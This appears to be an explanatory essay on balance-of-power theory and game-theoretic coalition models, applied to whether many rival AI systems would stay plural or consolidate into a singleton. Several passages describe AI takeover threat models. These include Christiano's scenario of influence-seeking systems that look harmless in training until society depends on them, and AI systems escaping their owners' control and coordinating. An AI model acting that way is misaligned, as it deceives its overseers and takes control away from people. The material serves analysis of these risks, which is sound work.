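# Balance-of-power theory and whether a world of many rival AI systems would stay plural

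## What does it mean for a world of rivals to stay multipolar?

Balance-of-power theory is a family of ideas in international relations about what happens when several independent states coexist with no government over them. Its central claim is that these states resist any state that comes close to dominating the rest, which prevents any one of them from ruling all the others. Scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, where several great powers coexisted for centuries. Other groups of rival states ended up under one ruler, as those of ancient China did in 221 BC. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask a similar question about whether many powerful AI systems would hold one another in check, or whether one of them, or a group acting as one, would come to dominate.

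The phrase "balance of power" has long caused confusion. The political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight meanings of it in 1953, and Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that politicians have even used it to mean their own country's supremacy. Scholars most often use it to mean a rough equality of power between two or more states. They disagree about how often such an equality lasts, and discussing that disagreement requires defined terms.

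### From many powers to one

Kaufman and colleagues, following the theorists Hedley Bull and Adam Watson, define a *system* as a group of states that each have to take the others' behaviour into account when making plans. The Inca Empire and Ming China coexisted for roughly a century but did not form a system, because neither figured in the other's plans. A system is in *anarchy* when no authority above its members can enforce agreements among them. The word does not imply disorder, and an anarchic system may be calm for decades.

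A *pole* is an actor strong enough that no other can ignore it or easily defeat it, and *polarity* is the number of poles. A system with one pole is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. Most members of most systems are not poles. Europe in 1900, for example, had some twenty states but only about six great powers.

*Hegemony* and *empire* describe control, not strength. A hegemon directs other states' external affairs, such as their alliances and wars, but may leave them to run their internal affairs. An empire governs the territories. Kaufman and colleagues, following the political scientist Michael Doyle, treat hegemony as a matter of degree and ask how much of the system one state controls, so a system can have two hegemons, each with its own dependants. They don't require an empire to cover the whole system either. Rome is the standard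 example of a single state that took over a whole system, yet it had Pictish and German tribes and the Parthian Empire across its borders. They therefore class a system as hierarchical once one member dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if a few holdouts remain.

*Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson, 1999) describes the long history of East Asia using seven configurations, from the most centralised to the least, because a count of poles was not fine enough.

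| Configuration | How power lies |
|---|---|
| Universal state or empire | One state takes in the whole system |
| Hegemonic | One great power has influence to match its capability and oversees subject states, which keep their internal autonomy |
| Unipolar, without hegemony | One great power lacks the influence to match its capability; the states around it are neither its subjects nor its tributaries |
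| Bipolar | Two great powers |
| Tripolar | Three great powers |
| Multipolar | More than three great powers |
| Nonpolar | Many ministates and no great power |

The table gives a system with three great powers its own label, though ordinary usage would call it multipolar. The distinction between hegemony and mere unipolarity is more useful, because the strongest state may not control the others. Many scholars described the world after 1991 as unipolar, for example, although the United States could not dictate the foreign policy of Russia or China. As the bottom row shows, a system can also be so fragmented that it has no poles, and then there is no balance among great powers.

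Wilkinson is sure that the seven labels on his scale mark different things, but less sure that they belong in a single order, since more than one dimension may be involved. He notes that other writers have used the word "feudal" both for arrangements he codes as hegemonic and for ones he codes as nonpolar, though the two sit near opposite ends of the scale.

A system stays plural as long as it keeps two or more poles. It *consolidates* when it goes from several poles to one, whether by conquest, by one member outgrowing the others, or by agreement. A system that falls from five poles to two is no longer multipolar, but it has not consolidated. Kaufman and colleagues count both bipolar and multipolar systems as balanced.

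### Singletons and decisive leads

Most writing on AI uses a different term, *singleton*, for the end of multipolarity. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart.

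The philosopher Nick Bostrom meant the concept of a singleton to be much broader than world government. It could include a world where all advanced societies came to hold fundamentally the same values. It could also include one where a moral code spread because its followers gave one another preferential treatment, until joining them was in everyone's interest. Either outcome would count if it produced coordinated action on a world scale. In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as avoiding a ruinous arms race. A singleton may still contain an enormous variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does.

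The number of agents in a world therefore does not determine its polarity. A billion AI systems bound by one enforceable charter would be a singleton, but a world with only four would be multipolar if nothing bound them. Distance also matters. Bostrom would not call a government of the whole Earth a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, because those colonies would be rivals in the same system.

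One route to a singleton, described in Bostrom's 2005 essay, is for an agency to gain a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough and then use its superiority to stop others from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her reading-group notes on the book, paraphrases the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

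Grace's notes distinguish whether an AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage from whether it will then use it to form a singleton. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it did not try to dominate the world with them, though people still argue over whether it could have. A singleton could also form by treaty among equals, without anyone ever holding a decisive lead.

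### Plurality, survival and peace

Someone who asks whether a balance of power "works" may be asking whether the system keeps several poles, whether a given member survives, or whether there is peace. These questions often have different answers.

Peace is the easiest thing to distinguish from multipolarity. Kaufman and colleagues set aside theories that link a balance of power to peace or war, because those theories explain a different outcome by a different cause. They are meant to predict whether two states will fight, based on how evenly matched the two are, while a theory of systemic balance is meant to predict whether anyone will come to dominate the whole system. Rivals can stay independent by fighting constant wars, and peace can come because a conqueror has ended their independence.

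A system of rival states can survive even when one of its members is destroyed, and the partitions of Poland are the classic example. In the 1760s the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe by area, but it had a weak central government and a small army. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria in particular feared that Russian gains would upset the regional balance. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement at the expense of Poland, which was not a party to the dispute. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland, and Russia moderated its demands on the Ottomans. Russia and Prussia took more territory in 1793. In 1795 the three powers divided what remained, and no fully independent Polish state existed again until 1918.

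Diplomats called this practice compensation: when one great power gained, the others took something of similar value to keep their relative positions the same. Kaufman and colleagues mention it as a normal way for great powers to keep their places when none of them is about to dominate. The partitions succeeded by that standard, since Russia, Prussia and Austria all remained great powers and none could absorb the others. The same concern for equality helped destroy Poland, because each neighbour's gain gave the other two a claim to a matching share. The three powers did not go to war with one another over the spoils, but the Poles fought Russia in 1792 and revolted in 1794.

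Bostrom (2017), in an essay on openness in AI development, puts humans in much the position of the Poles. He compares a world of several powerful AI systems to seventeenth-century Europe, with the systems as the stronger states and human populations as little principalities that hope for safety by joining the winning coalition. In a bleaker analogy, he notes that the existence of many competing modern humans did little for the long-term prospects of the other hominid species that shared the planet with them. He also sketches a hopeful version, in which AI systems with different goals compete for customers and investors by offering good terms, much as companies do, but he doubts that humans would fare well in it without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the systems. All of these scenarios are multipolar, but they differ in what happens to those who are not among the major powers.

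### The question for AI

The picture of many AI systems matters because some researchers have changed how they imagine a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote the first widely read *slow-failure scenario*, in which humans gradually lose control to many systems. He thought failure would probably look more like this than like the stereotype of a single malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity.

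*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) describes a failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, but helps less with what those measures stand for, such as value to consumers or actual safety. People correct the measures for a while, until the task becomes too complex for human reasoning, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers have trouble removing them because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so these systems can score as well as honest ones. They make themselves useful and appear harmless for as long as doing so serves their aims. Their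 incentives change once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then sets off a cascade of failures, after which humans share the world with several powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove. Christiano adds that the same result could arrive without violence, and that both parts assume AI is fairly widely used, which he thinks is less likely the faster AI progresses.

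One objection to expecting a lasting multipolar world is that systems that seek influence have reason to take it from their rivals as well as from humans. On this view, a world of many misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, is only a stage before one of them, or a bloc of them, takes everything. Bostrom leans toward this view. He wrote in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not end up forming a singleton. In 2017 he granted that a balance among AI systems might for a time stop any of them from harming human interests, but doubted that anyone could be confident it would last. If the objection is right, slow failure and sudden takeover both end with one system or bloc in control. If it is wrong, several powers, perhaps none of them human, will continue to deal with one another in the long run.

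To tell whether a world of rivals has stayed multipolar, one has to know which actors to count. Kaufman and colleagues face the same difficulty with states. They generally count whatever acts autonomously in dealings between states, especially if it controls military force. They admit that some cases are hard to classify, such as Hezbollah after 1990, because it might be an actor in its own right, a part of the Lebanese state, or an instrument of Syria or Iran. With AI, the candidates are states, the firms that build and run the systems, and the systems themselves.

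States are the obvious poles at present because they command armies and courts and can seize or close companies on their territory. A firm would become a pole if its AI systems gave it capabilities that governments could not easily counter. Bostrom wrote in a 2017 essay that a single corporation or small group was more likely to make a critical advance in algorithms than to gain a similar lead by controlling most of the world's computing power, over which governments have some control. Firms may therefore have a better chance of becoming poles if AI progress is limited mainly by ideas, while a shortage of hardware would favor states.

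AI systems become poles only when they pursue their own goals and others cannot easily stop them. High capability is not enough. Grace observes that all the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties control different copies and use them for different purposes. Conversely, systems with different owners would amount to one pole if they shared goals and could coordinate.

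The handover from one kind of pole to another would also be hard to date. Christiano imagines military leaders who keep their nominal authority until they issue an order and find it ignored. Until that day, an observer would have counted their state as the pole, perhaps years after it had stopped being one. Even when nothing is hidden, the number of poles can depend on whether one counts states, firms or AI systems. Two states might each be home to three AI firms, and all six firms might run systems that descend from a single open model. That world is bipolar if one counts states, and multipolar if firms have become powers in their own right. It would become unipolar if the systems escaped their owners' control and acted together.

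## Why would rivals stop one of them from dominating?

The best-known argument that several rival powers will last comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argues that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever states wish to survive and nobody rules over them. The states need not value a balance or aim for one. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics, in which competing firms drive prices down even though each would like prices to be high.

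### From anarchy to a restored balance

A state that wants to survive has to provide for its own defence, because there is no authority to rescue it. It cannot be sure of its neighbours' intentions, which may change with the next ruler, so it watches what they can do. The strongest state can do the most harm, so if it pulls far ahead, the others have reason to resist it even before it has threatened any of them.

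States can balance *internally*, by building up their own economies and armed forces, or *externally*, by strengthening their own alliance or trying to weaken the opposing one. For Waltz, internal balancing includes *emulation*, in which weaker states copy the weapons, institutions and practices that put the leader ahead. After Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1871, for example, several other powers adopted conscription and a general staff on the Prussian model. Both kinds of balancing reduce the leader's advantage, and Waltz expected that a disrupted balance would return in one way or another.

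Jack Levy, another political scientist, wrote in *What Do Great Powers Balance Against and When?* (2004) that the many versions of this argument share the claim that balancing by the leading states keeps hegemonies from forming in systems of several states. In *Balances and Balancing* (2003), he described two ways this happens. An expansionist state may hold back because it expects a coalition to block it, or it may go ahead and a coalition may beat it back. The possibility of deterrence makes the theory harder to test, because if a state never attacked, historians have no coalition to study.

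### The cost of resisting

The standard objection draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a coalition stops one state from dominating, all the others keep their independence, including those that contributed nothing. Each state therefore has an incentive to leave the fighting to others, which is called buck-passing, and the resistance may be too small or too late.

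The wars against Napoleon show how long rivals can take to unite against a dominant power. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia. It went to war in 1806, and he destroyed most of its army within weeks, before the Russians could help. Austria stayed out of that war, then fought him in 1809 without Prussia or Russia. In 1812 both Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him invade Russia. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain did not all fight him at once until 1813, after that invasion had failed. *Balancing, Stability, and War*, an article comparing the Napoleonic period with the Cold War, concludes that states did not balance against France until 1813, though France endangered the international system as much as the Soviet Union later did. That conclusion is debatable, because the earlier coalitions were real attempts to stop him. They failed partly because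 the great powers kept fighting him one or two at a time.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and self-interest, reply that the temptation to pass the buck varies predictably. Kaufman and colleagues identify two factors, distance and strength. A neighbour of the would-be hegemon should be readier to resist than a distant state, because it is the most likely victim and can fight from its own defences. A strong state should be readier than a weak one, because its contribution could decide the result. Very weak states will hide or submit, while middling ones will hedge by cooperating with the leader and encouraging others to oppose it. This only partly answers the objection, because the neighbours most exposed to attack are also the easiest to overwhelm, and they may prefer a mild form of hegemony to destruction.

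States may also disagree about whom to resist. If several great powers want to dominate, acting against one can help another, and a coalition that defeats a hegemon may allow another to take its place.

Internal balancing partly avoids the free-rider problem, since a state that builds up its own army keeps the benefit. But Kaufman and colleagues note that reforms that increase a state's power harm influential people within it, who therefore have strong reason to block them. Waltz answered that states that keep ignoring outside pressure will suffer for it. But if several of the leader's rivals fail to adapt and perish, fewer great powers remain, and the theory was supposed to explain why this would not lead to hegemony.

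### Joining the strongest

Some states go further than passing the buck and take the leader's side, which is called *bandwagoning*. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states bandwagon mostly to get something they want, whereas scholars had usually treated it as giving in to a threat. On his account, states balance to protect what they have, but they may bandwagon even when nobody is threatening them. Mussolini brought Italy into the Second World War in June 1940, when France was close to defeat and he hoped for a share of the spoils.

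Bandwagoning can threaten a multipolar system because each new partner makes the leader stronger, which makes joining it more attractive to the next. Schweller observes that political leaders have often believed this happens, even while scholars insisted that states balance. In 1947 the American official Dean Acheson warned the cabinet that if Greece came under Soviet control, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe.

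The dispute depends on whether great powers bandwagon, meaning that they side with the strongest state, since the smallest states add little to its strength. A great power that joins the leader risks its own independence by making hegemony more likely, so a far-sighted one should refuse. Great powers have not always been far-sighted. The Soviet Union made a pact with Germany in August 1939 and took eastern Poland, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

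### Power and threat

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states usually balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a rival seems depends on its total power, nearness, offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps explain why the coalitions against Germany in both world wars grew larger than they needed to be to match its strength.

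Schweller reviewed several objections to Walt's theory. Robert Kaufman pointed out that the Western democracies were slow to oppose Hitler, which should have been an easy case for the theory. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously from March 1939. Steven David argued that Third World leaders often fear rebels and rivals at home more than foreign armies, and may side with a hostile power to deal with these domestic threats. Schweller thought Walt's theory could accommodate this too, as balancing against the most dangerous threat, and concluded that it held up fairly well as an account of alliances.

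Walt's balance-of-threat theory gives less reason to expect that a system will keep several poles. Suppose a small state fears its neighbour and allies with the strongest power in the system for protection. Walt can call this balancing because the neighbour is the greater threat, but Kaufman and colleagues call it bandwagoning because it helps the one state that might dominate everybody. A system could therefore end in hegemony even if every state balanced against threats as Walt describes.

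### Three centuries of European practice

The historian Paul Schroeder compared these ideas with some 300 years of European politics in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). Neo-realism, a school associated above all with Waltz, explains what states do mainly by their position in an anarchic system. Schroeder found that states often did something other than balance. Some hid, for example by declaring neutrality. Others bandwagoned, as smaller powers did with Russia after Peter the Great defeated Sweden, mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. Others tried to control a conflict through law or shared institutions, which Schroeder called transcending. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of its smallest states could not stop Austria or Prussia by force, so they appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own.

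The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman answered Schroeder, and he replied, in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). The Elmans accepted that his evidence was a problem for Waltz, who expected states to balance in the aggregate, but denied that it damaged neo-realism as a whole. They argued that in most of Schroeder's cases states were responding to outside dangers and opportunities in their own interest, and that hiding or joining the stronger side can be a sensible response. They added that Waltz himself expected buck-passing in multipolar systems. Schroeder replied that they had protected the theory by making it compatible with anything a state might do.

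Schroeder has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether several poles will last. A theory that fits hiding, joining and resisting equally well may describe self-interest correctly, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will stop the strongest state. His findings leave unexplained, however, why Europe kept several great powers throughout the period he studied. Either states balanced on the few occasions when it mattered most, or something besides balancing held back the strongest state.

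### The rising cost of expansion

One possible barrier to domination is the difficulty of conquest. In the early 1960s, the economist Kenneth Boulding coined the term *loss-of-strength gradient* for the rate at which a state's power falls with distance from its home base. Power falls because troops and supplies have to travel farther and orders take longer to arrive.

A simple example shows why this protects weaker states. Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at home, and state B, 500 kilometres away, has a strength of 70. If each loses 10 points for every 100 kilometres its forces travel, A can bring only 50 points to B's capital and will fail to take it. The two are equally strong 400 kilometres from A, so A controls most of the land between them, but B survives. If railways then halve the loss for both, A reaches B's capital with 75 points and can conquer it. In general, A can defeat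 B at home only if

*strength of A − strength of B > gradient × distance*.

A state can stay independent without allies if its stronger rivals are far enough away. But better transport can end that independence even if neither side's strength at home changes.

Robert Gilpin used a broader version of this reasoning in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A state expands for as long as the next gain brings in more than it costs. As the state grows, costs rise and returns diminish, partly because it has to govern new subjects who may resist. Past some point, further conquest weakens the state. Growth can also create new opponents. Kaufman and colleagues describe how an empire that absorbs the states on its borders meets peoples from outside the system, who may build their own states in response. The historian Ludwig Dehio credited Europe's long balance to the repeated arrival of powers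 from the edge of the system, notably Russia and the United States.

These costs limit how large a state can grow, but a state may be able to take over the whole system before it reaches that limit. Gilpin thought this was often true in earlier civilisations, where the usual pattern was for one state to unify the system under its rule. Better transport and weapons made distant conquest easier. A larger state could provide security at a lower cost per subject and remove tolls on trade. When most wealth came from farmland, taking land made a state richer and stronger. Kaufman and colleagues use the term *cumulativity* for how easily a conqueror can turn what it takes into further power. The higher the cumulativity, the easier it is for one state to overturn a balance. Like Waltz, Gilpin was a realist, but he did not expect balancing to stop the leader.

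### How a state can overcome both brakes

The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui thinks most theorists have paid too little attention to how a would-be conqueror responds to these obstacles. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), she groups balancing and the rising cost of expansion as a "logic of balancing". She contrasts this with a "logic of domination", which consists of the methods a state can use to defeat both.

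Divide-and-conquer strategies work against alliances. The leader can offer one rival a share of the gains, promise to leave another alone, and attack a third. This exploits the same incentives that lead states to pass the buck or bandwagon. Kaufman and colleagues add that such tactics are likely to work best when one state has already pulled ahead, which is when the others most need to cooperate. The same method can work inside a rival state, where the attacker bribes officials or plays factions against each other.

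Hui calls a second group of methods "Machiavellian". They include deception, which works best on states that can be tempted by a promise of gain, and brutality. Machiavelli advised rulers to cripple their victims because people with minor injuries will seek revenge. Hui finds similar advice in the *Sunzi*, the Chinese military classic known in English as *The Art of War*, which also recommends stratagems because they use fewer resources than battles.

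Her third method is self-strengthening reform, by which a state raises a national army, centralises its taxes and appoints officials on merit. Waltz would call this internal balancing, but Hui objects that the term assumes a defensive purpose. A state that becomes better at raising soldiers and money can use them to resist a hegemon or to become one. Better administration also makes expansion easier, because it lets a conqueror supply distant campaigns, hold new territory and collect taxes there. Such a state needs allies less, so it can keep more of the spoils and has less to fear if an ally defects.

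Competition pushes all states to find more resources for war, but it does not determine how they find them. Some rulers hire mercenaries, borrow from financiers and sell public offices, which is easier in the short run but does less to build a lasting administration. If one state reforms while its rivals rely on these methods, the gap between them will widen. Hui concludes that domination is no less possible than balance, and uses the argument to explain why ancient China and early modern Europe ended so differently. The weakness of her theory is that once the outcome is known, one can always credit it to the winner's skill. A fair test has to measure how far each state had reformed, and how divided its opponents were, before anyone had won.

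### What each version predicts

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that balance-of-power theory fits Europe and perhaps some other self-contained continental systems, but not the global maritime system. Sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory, so other great powers have less reason to combine against them.

It also helps to test what states do separately from how the system ends up. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009) distinguishes balance-of-power theory from theories of balancing, which concern behaviour, and from theories of power balances, which concern the distribution of power. States may balance and still lose, and a system may keep several poles because conquest is not worthwhile. Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition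 of international politics.

| Version | What should happen when one state pulls ahead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | The others balance, and any hegemony soon gives way to two or more poles | Long-lasting hegemonies in many separate systems |
| Levy and Thompson | Great powers combine against a leading land power, but seldom against a leading sea power | Lasting hegemony in self-contained continental systems, or regular coalitions against sea powers |
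| Walt | States ally against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest | States that could resist usually join the side that threatens them most |
| Collective action (Olson) | Resistance is late and too small, especially from distant states | Prompt, large coalitions whose members share the costs |
| Schweller | Satisfied states resist; dissatisfied ones join the leader if they can gain by it | Dissatisfied states regularly refuse a share of the spoils |
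| Gilpin | The leader expands until further gains cost more than they bring, often as far as hegemony | Hegemony is rare even where conquest is cheap and profitable |
| Hui | Either outcome is possible; domination is likelier if the leader divides its rivals and reforms more than they do | Divided rivals and superior reforms make no difference to the outcome |

The collapse of the Soviet Union tested Waltz's version of the theory by leaving the United States as the only superpower. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), Waltz and other neo-realists argued in the 1990s that new great powers would soon emerge and restore the balance. No great-power alliance formed against the United States in the next two decades. China's rise since then fits their prediction of a new great power better than their timing, and a country can grow rich for reasons unrelated to balancing. Waltz maintained that a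 balance would return but conceded that his theory could not predict when. Levy and Thompson would not have expected an alliance against the United States, because it is a leading sea power.

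## When does a coalition hold, and when does one member win?

Waltz and Hui reach opposite conclusions partly because neither specifies how much strength it takes to win, or what the winners do with the spoils. Game theorists and computer modellers have to choose these rules before they can calculate anything. Their models are far simpler than any real system of states, but researchers can change one rule at a time and see whether several powers still survive.

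### Which states can the others eliminate?

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published one of the best-known models in 1986 and extended it with Gregory Rose in a 1989 book, *The Balance of Power*. In the model, several states each hold part of a fixed stock of resources, say 100 units. Any coalition with more than half of the total can defeat everyone outside it and take their resources. In the basic version, fighting uses up no resources, distance does not matter, and every state knows how strong the others are.

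Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. A system whose states keep taking provinces from one another but never destroy anyone has system stability without resource stability. System stability is a stricter standard than staying multipolar. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle 1998) defines it as requiring that every state be able to guarantee its own existence, so one doomed ministate makes a system unstable even if it has five secure great powers.

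In this model, a state's safety depends on whether it is *essential*, meaning that at least one winning coalition would lose its majority without it.

Suppose A has 40 units, B has 35 and C has 25. Any two together have a majority and none has one alone, so all three are essential. A and B plan to attack C and have to agree on how to divide its 25 units. If A took more than 10, it would pass 50 and could destroy B next, so B will refuse. A will not let B take more than 15, for the same reason. The only division both can accept leaves each with exactly 50.

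C can offer A the same result without a war by giving it 10 units, which leaves A with 50, B with 35 and C with 15. A has nothing more to gain by attacking, because any partner would still stop it from passing 50. B and C together have 50, which is not a majority, so they cannot defeat A. C has lost two-fifths of its resources but kept its independence. It would have had to give B 15 units for the same protection, so it loses least by giving resources to the strongest state. The peace is very unequal, and it would end if A's economy later grew slightly faster than the others'.

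Now suppose that A, B and C have 30 units each and a fourth state, D, has 10. Any two of the larger states have 60, while one of them and D have only 40, so every winning coalition that includes D would still win without it. D is therefore inessential, and the others can divide it among themselves. D cannot save itself by giving its units away, because raising one of the others to 50 would take 20 units and it has only 10. Afterwards the three survivors have about 33 units each and are all essential. The system remains multipolar, as Europe did after the partitions of Poland. Bostrom compares human populations to little principalities, and they would be in D's position if their support never decided a contest between AI systems.

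D's problem depends on how power is divided among the other states as well as on its own small size. If two states had 45 units each and D had 10, either would need D for a majority against the other, so D would be essential. A weak state can therefore be safer alongside two very strong states than alongside three middling ones.

In the last case, A has 55 units, B has 25 and C has 20. A has a majority alone, so it takes everything even if B and C unite against it. This result depends on the rule that a bare majority is enough to win. If an attacker needed more than 60 units to overcome the defenders, B and C could hold out by uniting. This kind of defensive advantage protects weaker states much as distance does in Boulding's account.

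The basic model also does not explain why coalition partners would keep their agreements. Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), therefore built a version in which states move in turn without an outside enforcer. They used it to ask when a balance of power, or a system of collective security in which all states resist any aggressor, would protect every state's sovereignty.

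### Allies that cannot trust one another

In the models of the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, the victim of an attack survives because its attackers distrust each other. His paper *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) treats conquest as something that takes time. Suppose A and B attack C, and C uses its forces against B, which leaves A unopposed. A absorbs C's resources and grows. B has to turn against A before A passes half of the total resources, because otherwise A will conquer B next. C therefore survives in a reduced form.

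How much C keeps depends on how quickly A can absorb C's resources compared with how quickly B can redirect its forces. If A can absorb C before B reacts, B's interest in saving C does not help C. Wagner suggests that the US-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany may be a real example, since neither country could stop the other from taking advantage of the division.

Timing also determines whether C can make itself safe by giving A enough to reach 50 units. According to Wagner, this works only if B cannot respond before C completes the transfer. If B can make a counter-offer first and A tries to profit from C's offer, B and C will both prefer to join forces against A. The same three states can therefore end up with different shares depending on who can reply to whom.

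Wagner showed that systems with a fixed total of resources and two to five actors can be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. This may be because two states are safe only if they are exactly equal, while three need only each hold less than half of the resources for every one of them to be essential to forming some majority. With four or more, there may be a state that no coalition needs to reach a majority. Wagner also found that some distributions produce peace as well as survival, and that the more stable of these are unequal.

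Wagner found that states may become less safe when they are better able to make binding agreements. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty to divide C equally and never attack each other, B would have no reason to rescue C. The political scientist William Riker had argued in 1962 that balance-of-power systems are unstable. Wagner objected that Riker had implicitly assumed that coalitions can enforce their agreements, which states under anarchy generally cannot do.

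*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models ruling groups such as juntas, but the reasoning applies to any actors that cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining members' total power can permanently expel the others, and the survivors divide the benefits in proportion to their power. Before joining a purge, each member has to consider whether it would be expelled next.

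Suppose a coalition has three members, A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third. But if B and C expelled A, C would have a majority of the remaining power and would expel B. Knowing this, B refuses to take part. The weaker member of each pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay. The coalition holds because any smaller group that could overthrow it would itself break up afterwards.

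If a fourth member with a power of 6 joins, the total rises to 18, of which 3, 4 and 5 together hold 12. They can expel 6, knowing that they will be safe with one another afterwards. Member 5 would refuse an alliance with 6 alone, because 6 would be the stronger partner and would soon expel it. A group of 3, 4 and 6 would hold together, but 3 would receive three-thirteenths of the benefits there, compared with three-twelfths in a group with 4 and 5. Both 3 and 4 therefore prefer the group with 5, so 6 is expelled despite being the strongest member.

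The newcomer would fare no better with a power of 10. It would be twice as strong as anyone else, but the other three would have a combined power of 12. It could expel them all and rule alone only if its power exceeded 12. Extra strength can therefore make an actor less safe until it is strong enough to defeat all the others combined.

Acemoglu and his colleagues also worked out which group sizes can last when members are nearly equal in strength and a majority decides. The sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each being twice the previous size plus one. A pair fails because the slightly stronger member expels the other. Groups of four, five and six fail because three members can expel the rest and then stay together. A group of seven is stable because three members are too few to win, and any larger group that expelled the rest would later split. So adding one member to a stable group of three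 makes it unstable, but adding four at once might not.

Applying both models to the same strengths shows how much depends on whether power can change hands.

| Strengths | If resources can change hands (Niou and Ordeshook's rules) | If strength stays with its owner (Acemoglu and colleagues' rules) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | All three survive | All three stay |
| 55, 25, 20 | 55 takes everything | 55 rules alone |
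| 31, 30, 29, 10 | The others can eliminate 10 | The others expel 31 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3 | All four survive | The others expel 6 |

In the bottom row, a transfer of strength could make an alliance between 6 and 4 safe, because they could split the total of 18 equally and neither could then destroy the other. When strength is not transferable, 6 cannot make itself less dangerous to 4. In the row above, the weakest member is useless under one set of rules but a welcome ally under the other, because it can add its strength to a majority but can never threaten its partners.

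In both models, nobody takes over if nobody has more than half of the power, at least while strength stays fixed and the stronger side always wins. Models that predict hegemony drop one of those conditions.

### Luck and momentum

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models wars in which luck affects who wins each battle. Each kingdom on a map has some resources and a ruler who can attack a neighbour. The winner takes the loser's kingdom and resources. The chance of winning depends on both sides' resources and on the technology of fighting, which determines how much an advantage in resources helps.

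A standard formula for contests of this kind gives a ruler with resources *x*, fighting a ruler with resources *y*, the following chance of victory:

*x^k ÷ (x^k + y^k)*

The number *k* represents the technology. Suppose that one ruler has 60 units, the other has 40, and the winner gets all 100. When *k* is 1, the stronger ruler wins 60% of the time and holds 60 units on average after the war, the same as before. When *k* is 2, the chance of winning rises to 69% and the average to 69 units, so the stronger ruler gains by attacking. When *k* is one half, the chance is only 55% and the average is 55 units, so the stronger ruler loses by fighting.

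With *k* above 1, each victory makes the winner a stronger favourite in its next war. Rulers also have a reason to strike early, before a neighbour absorbs someone else and becomes too strong to resist. Conquest can continue until one kingdom is left. With *k* below 1, a ruler who wins a war becomes a tempting target for smaller neighbours, so rulers have more reason to wait and several kingdoms may survive. The outcome also depends heavily on the assumption that conquered resources are fully usable at once, which is the extreme case of what Kaufman and colleagues call cumulativity. If the winner could use only half of what it took, the stronger ruler in the example would expect about 55 units with *k* at 2, and would do better not to attack.

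The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica made a more general prediction of hegemony in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013). In their model, societies compete for land, and the stronger state usually wins but occasionally loses. They ask which arrangement the system will be in most often over a period long enough for unlikely events to happen.

A made-up example shows why hegemony tends to win out. Suppose a weaker side has a one in ten chance of an upset each decade. In a divided system, one upset may be enough to let some state outgrow the rest, which would take about a century on average. A hegemon can recover from a single loss, so rebels might need three upsets in a row to break it up. The chance of that in any given three decades is one in a thousand, so the average wait would be roughly 10,000 years. Such a system would spend about 99% of its time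 under one ruler, even though nobody planned it and every state tried to balance.

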